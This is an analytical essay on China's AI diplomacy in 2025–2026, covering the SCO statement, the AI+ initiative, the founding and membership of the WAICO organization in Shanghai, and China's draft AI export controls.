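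The nine agreed to support the UN's central role in AI decisions, to cooperate on training and investment, and to coordinate technical standards. Cooperation on AI applications and funding for investment projects would be voluntary. They also welcomed China's capacity-building plan and its Group of Friends, neither of which appears in the declaration's AI passages. That may be why India stayed out, but this is a guess. India often separates itself from Chinese projects at the SCO. The Wire's *After June Rebuff, India Backs SCO Statement Condemning Israeli, US Strikes* (2025) notes that India again declined to endorse the Belt and Road in the same declaration. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* describes the Indian government as willing to engage with WAICO but not to join immediately.

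The declaration that India did sign was a quiet diplomatic success for China. Its members emphasize that all countries have an "equal right to develop and use AI", in line with the 2024 UN resolution. But the resolution mentions only "equal opportunities", and the stronger phrase comes from China's AI initiative. Ten governments, including India's, therefore attributed China's wording to the UN. Neither the statement nor the declaration's AI passages mention WAICO, although Li had proposed it only five weeks earlier.

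### AI under the development label

Three weeks after Tianjin, China returned to development. It proposed the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) on 23 September, at the New York meeting on the GDI. "AI+" means applying AI across the economy and public services. The ministry calls on countries to run five "campaigns":

- public wellbeing, especially health care and education
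- scientific and technological research
- industry, both old and new
- culture, including the restoration and digital preservation of heritage
- training people to use AI

The culture campaign promotes "exchanges and mutual learning among civilizations", the GCI's theme. The proposal barely covers governance. The ministry refers once to development and security reinforcing each other, but it proposes no testing, safety rules or institution and announces no funding. It treats AI as a tool for the GDI's goals, much as China's first GDI paper did in 2021, and leaves the rules for AI to other initiatives.

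### Repair or replacement?

Henry Tugendhat argues in the Washington Institute's *China's Global Initiatives Are Worth Taking Seriously* (2025) that vagueness helps the GGI, much as Fravel thought it helped the GSI, because governments that want different reforms can all support it and China can later claim successes under its name. His example is Syria's new government, whose army includes fighters from a group that China considers terrorist. That government would probably avoid the GSI but could endorse the GGI as a harmless principle.

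Tugendhat is less hopeful about what reform would deliver. China has blocked proposals to change the Security Council's permanent membership, a change that Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia have long wanted. It also spent US$41 billion on cotton subsidies between 2010 and 2019, which hurt poor exporters such as Benin and Mali. Once the GGI becomes specific, some of its supporters will find they disagree with China.

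The AI texts fit this argument well. The UN resolution was broad and cautious, and attracted 143 co-sponsors, including the United States, China's main rival. The SCO statement endorsed particular Chinese projects, and one of the organization's only ten members did not support it.

Two articles from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describe a more ambitious project. *SCO Summit Focuses on Shaping Emerging Frontiers* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) finds little substance in the GGI but treats it as a statement of intent to shape the international order. It suggests that the SCO could help spread Chinese technology, and notes that an SCO forum on AI earlier in 2025 promoted products from leading Chinese companies. Kwok (2025), in *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid*, goes further and argues that China is building parallel institutions to bypass those the West dominates. Kwok's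 main example is the International Organization for Mediation, a new body in Hong Kong that a Chinese diplomat presented as a supplement to existing ways of settling disputes.

The Chinese government's concept paper replies that reform means making existing institutions work better, especially for developing countries, not overturning the existing order or creating "another framework outside the current international system". China's record on AI up to then gives this claim some support. China had worked through the General Assembly, agreed to language acceptable to Washington, and backed the UN's new panel and dialogue. Kwok thinks China has had little success in getting its preferred language into UN resolutions. The 2024 resolution is a partial exception, since China wrote it, but many of the AI initiative's sharpest phrases are not in it.

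WAICO is harder to reconcile with the denial. Kwok says the AI initiative had already called for such an organization, but in 2023 China wanted to discuss an institution within the UN framework, and by 2025 it had proposed one of its own, based in Shanghai. This change supports Kwok's argument better than anything in the GGI's five principles. An organization outside the UN can still support the UN's work, though, as China said WAICO would. In September 2025 WAICO had no charter or members, so it was not yet clear whether it would.

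## A China-led AI organization and the dispute over its purpose, October 2025 to December 2026

### From Gyeongju to Shanghai

WAICO's first 29 members signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization. Xi had promoted the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. APEC's 21 member economies around the Pacific include the United States and Japan, so Xi was addressing a wider audience than the developing countries China usually addresses on AI. By August 2026, only five APEC members besides China had signed: Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam.

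The State Council Information Office promoted WAICO again on 17 June 2026, at a press conference on the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China was stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called WAICO a major step in practising multilateralism and an answer to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Officials now presented WAICO as part of China's general campaign to reform global governance, a link they had not made in the GGI's concept paper nine months earlier.

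Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names five of the other signatories: deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a Kremlin official, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 AI initiative the next day and said every nation needed a seat at the table.

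Guterres was right about the subject matter, but WAICO is outside the UN framework in which China had first wanted to discuss such an institution. His presence gave WAICO prestige but did not give the UN any control over it.

### What the members agreed to

The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to promoting "international cooperation and global governance" on AI. Li had described the organization mostly as a means of cooperation, so the mention of governance brought it closer to the institution China suggested in 2023.

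SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a project that European standards bodies run in China, explains the structure. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join. WAICO has three priorities:

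- helping developing countries use AI, through policy exchanges, training, technical cooperation and joint research
- matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and building open-source projects together
- supporting the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact

China had proposed nearly all of this before. The first priority repeats the 2024 capacity-building plan, and the second develops the "matchmaking events" in the July 2025 action plan.

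*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO is to harmonize technical standards and make AI systems work together. This may be its most consequential task, because if members adopt standards that Chinese products already meet, those products become easier to buy and competing ones harder to integrate. None of the tasks that SESEC and RCC describe would require members to submit their AI systems to inspection or to restrict dangerous ones.

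WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the ceremony, according to SESEC. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in August that little was known about how it would work or who would pay for it. These details will largely determine how much control China has. Brazil or Indonesia could block a Chinese proposal if the Council decided by consensus, but China would have influence under almost any voting rule if it supplied most of the budget.

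On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement, formally approving it under Chinese law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first to ratify it and would now work to get the organization running, Xinhua reported. Nearly four months after the signing, WAICO had an agreement and a host city but was not yet operating.

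### Xi's speech and pledges

Xi announced WAICO's creation at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that he organized his proposals around openness and development, then security, then mutual learning between civilizations, and finally global governance. These themes closely match his four global initiatives, in the order he announced them. The foreign ministry's 2023 headings for the AI initiative had left out civilization. The match could be a speechwriter's habit, but it shows how easily Chinese officials can now fit AI into the series of initiatives.

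Xi also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. American chip controls were the obvious target. He then made three pledges:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the SCO and BRICS
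- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

These pledges are more specific than most of what China offered in 2024, when its one verifiable commitment was ten workshops. They are also fairly small. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country. At least one of the centres has a predecessor: Basu notes that China opened an AI cooperation centre for BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025. Xinhua reported no sum of money for any of the pledges, whereas the GDI had its own fund within a year.

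Xi made the offers to developing countries and regional groupings in general, so a government may be able to benefit without joining WAICO. India, for example, belongs to both the SCO and BRICS and could in principle use their centres.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing. This brought the total to 37 states. The table follows SESEC's list, which counts Russia as Asian.

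| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo Republic, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
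| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the foreign ministry's count was 38, though Guo did not name the newest member.

All nine states that signed the SCO's AI statement in Tianjin joined WAICO. India, the only SCO member that had not signed the statement, did not join. Among BRICS members, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa had signed up to WAICO by August, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. No European Union member joined, nor did the United States, Britain, Japan or South Korea.

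Among Arab states, only Algeria, Oman and Sudan signed, although most had endorsed the GDI. The Gulf states with the largest AI plans buy advanced American chips, which may have given them a reason to wait. Indonesia, by contrast, had held back from endorsing the GSI but was among WAICO's first members, presumably because help with AI is easier to accept than a set of security principles.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technology of their own. China is the only member with a leading developer of AI models.

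### Endorsing and joining

WAICO, with 38 members, looks small beside China's other initiatives, but the counts for each measure very different things. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, says that more than three-quarters of the world's countries have joined the Belt and Road. Nearly 160 states and organizations have endorsed the GGI.

| Initiative | What a supporter does | Count |
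|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road | Signs a non-binding memorandum with Beijing | More than three-quarters of all countries |
| GDI | Expresses support | Over 100 countries and organizations |
| GDI | Joins the Group of Friends | 80 in 2024 |
| GGI | Expresses support | Nearly 160 states and organizations |
| GGI | Joins the Group of Friends | Over 60 |
| WAICO | Signs the founding agreement, then ratifies it | 38 signatories |

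An endorsement may be only a phrase in a joint statement, as Fravel found with the GSI. The totals for the GDI and GGI also mix states with organizations, so they can include some governments twice. Signing WAICO's agreement requires an authorized representative and leads to a domestic decision on whether to ratify it. Anyone can also check the list of signatories, which isn't possible with China's count of GSI supporters.

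Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening ceremony in Shanghai, and Xinhua reported that he and the other guest speakers were confident WAICO would play an important role. But Thailand was not among the 37 signatories two weeks later.

WAICO's 38 signatures are therefore better evidence of commitment than the GGI's 160 endorsements, but they are weaker evidence that members share China's views on AI governance. A government might sign to get training, to improve relations with Beijing, or to have a say in an organization that China was going to create anyway.

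### Norms, projects or customers?

Two months before the signing, Basu argued that China wants the world to accept its approach to AI, which puts state control ahead of individual liberties. Basu drew a comparison with the history of the internet. Few governments copied China's online censorship at first, but China sold networks and facial recognition systems abroad, and many governments now block content or shut the internet down. Basu conceded that they mostly do so for domestic reasons, which weakens the comparison. Basu expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among a smaller group of countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

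The agreement gives this argument some support. The 2024 General Assembly resolution never mentions sovereignty, although Basu says it links AI to national sovereignty. According to SESEC, WAICO's members undertake to respect both sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". China could apparently get more of its preferred language into an agreement among willing states than into a UN text that needed American consent.

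Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing proposed, but by the end of July more than 30 of them had signed, including democracies such as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Basu's broader expectation, that these countries would work with several powers and not adopt all of China's views, has proved more accurate. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had already joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, the Western-led group that SESEC sees as WAICO's counterpart.

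Ethiopia's explanation for joining also fits this expectation. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), its technology ministry talks about digital transformation, international cooperation, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The ministry does not mention sovereignty or criticize Western rules, and Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, would have had every reason to report such remarks.

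In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that organizations gain influence by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards, until one way of doing things becomes normal. In Caster's view, China doesn't need members to agree with it from the start, and they could later promote its approach in forums that matter more. As evidence, Caster cites China's behaviour at the UN, where it prefers government-controlled processes to those that give companies and civil society a large role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. In the week of the signing, China also submitted a position paper to the UN that promoted "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own part of the internet.

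WAICO could plausibly spread norms this way, but there is no sign yet that it has, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. The content of the 5,000 training places would be a good place to look for evidence, since a course on regulating online content could do much more to promote cyber sovereignty than one on predicting floods.

Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to start from norms. In the same collection, she describes WAICO as mostly a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and finds its vagueness typical of recent Chinese initiatives. The older BRICS centre and the recycled priorities in the agreement support this view. She expects China to gain a wider set of partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. If norms spread, she thinks they will do so more through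 infrastructure and models than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could benefit everyone by encouraging better testing, since some leading Chinese models are easier than Western ones to trick into ignoring their safety rules.

Blablová's reading fits the record so far better than Caster's. The two are compatible, because an organization that starts as a container for existing projects can become something more once it has staff, working groups and regular meetings.

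SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road, another open structure in which China works mainly with countries that lack what it can supply. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will have real influence or end up using Chinese-led standards by default. The comparison fits the supplier-customer relationship but not the legal form. The Belt and Road rests on separate memoranda with Beijing and has no council where other members could outvote or delay China.

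Belt and Road construction has brought Chinese firms large contracts, but spreading Chinese AI may earn them less. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, writes in the CEIAS collection that China wants to make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the world's default. These models are cheap enough to spread quickly in the Global South, but a company that gives its model away can't charge much for it, and fierce competition in China pushes prices down further. If García Herrero is right, wide use of Chinese AI through WAICO could bring Beijing influence while the companies behind it struggle to make a profit.

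Beijing says WAICO provides an international public good. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, so that all countries could share the benefits of AI. WAICO's open membership, Xi's pledges and the interest of governments that had their own reasons to sign are all consistent with this explanation. But Chinese officials have not explained why this work needed a new organization in Shanghai when the UN already had a resolution, a Group of Friends and a new dialogue on the same subject.

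### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi criticized the overuse of national security in AI, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

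The exemption matters for WAICO because the open models García Herrero describes are the main thing China can offer the organization's poorer members. A ministry in Kenya or Laos could keep running a model it had already downloaded. In this respect, China's conduct is consistent with its 2023 call for open-source AI.

Access to future releases is less certain. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, but the government could still refuse a licence. A country that wanted to keep its data at home by running one of China's restricted models on its own computers would need Beijing's permission. It would not need permission to use the model through a website. The draft therefore favours the arrangement that makes customers most dependent on the Chinese supplier, which fits poorly with the emphasis on sovereignty in WAICO's agreement.

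The proposal doesn't strictly contradict the AI initiative, in which China objected to "malicious" obstruction, because China can say that its own controls have a legitimate purpose. The United States says the same about its chip controls. China now seems to object more to the barriers other countries impose on it than to technology barriers in general.
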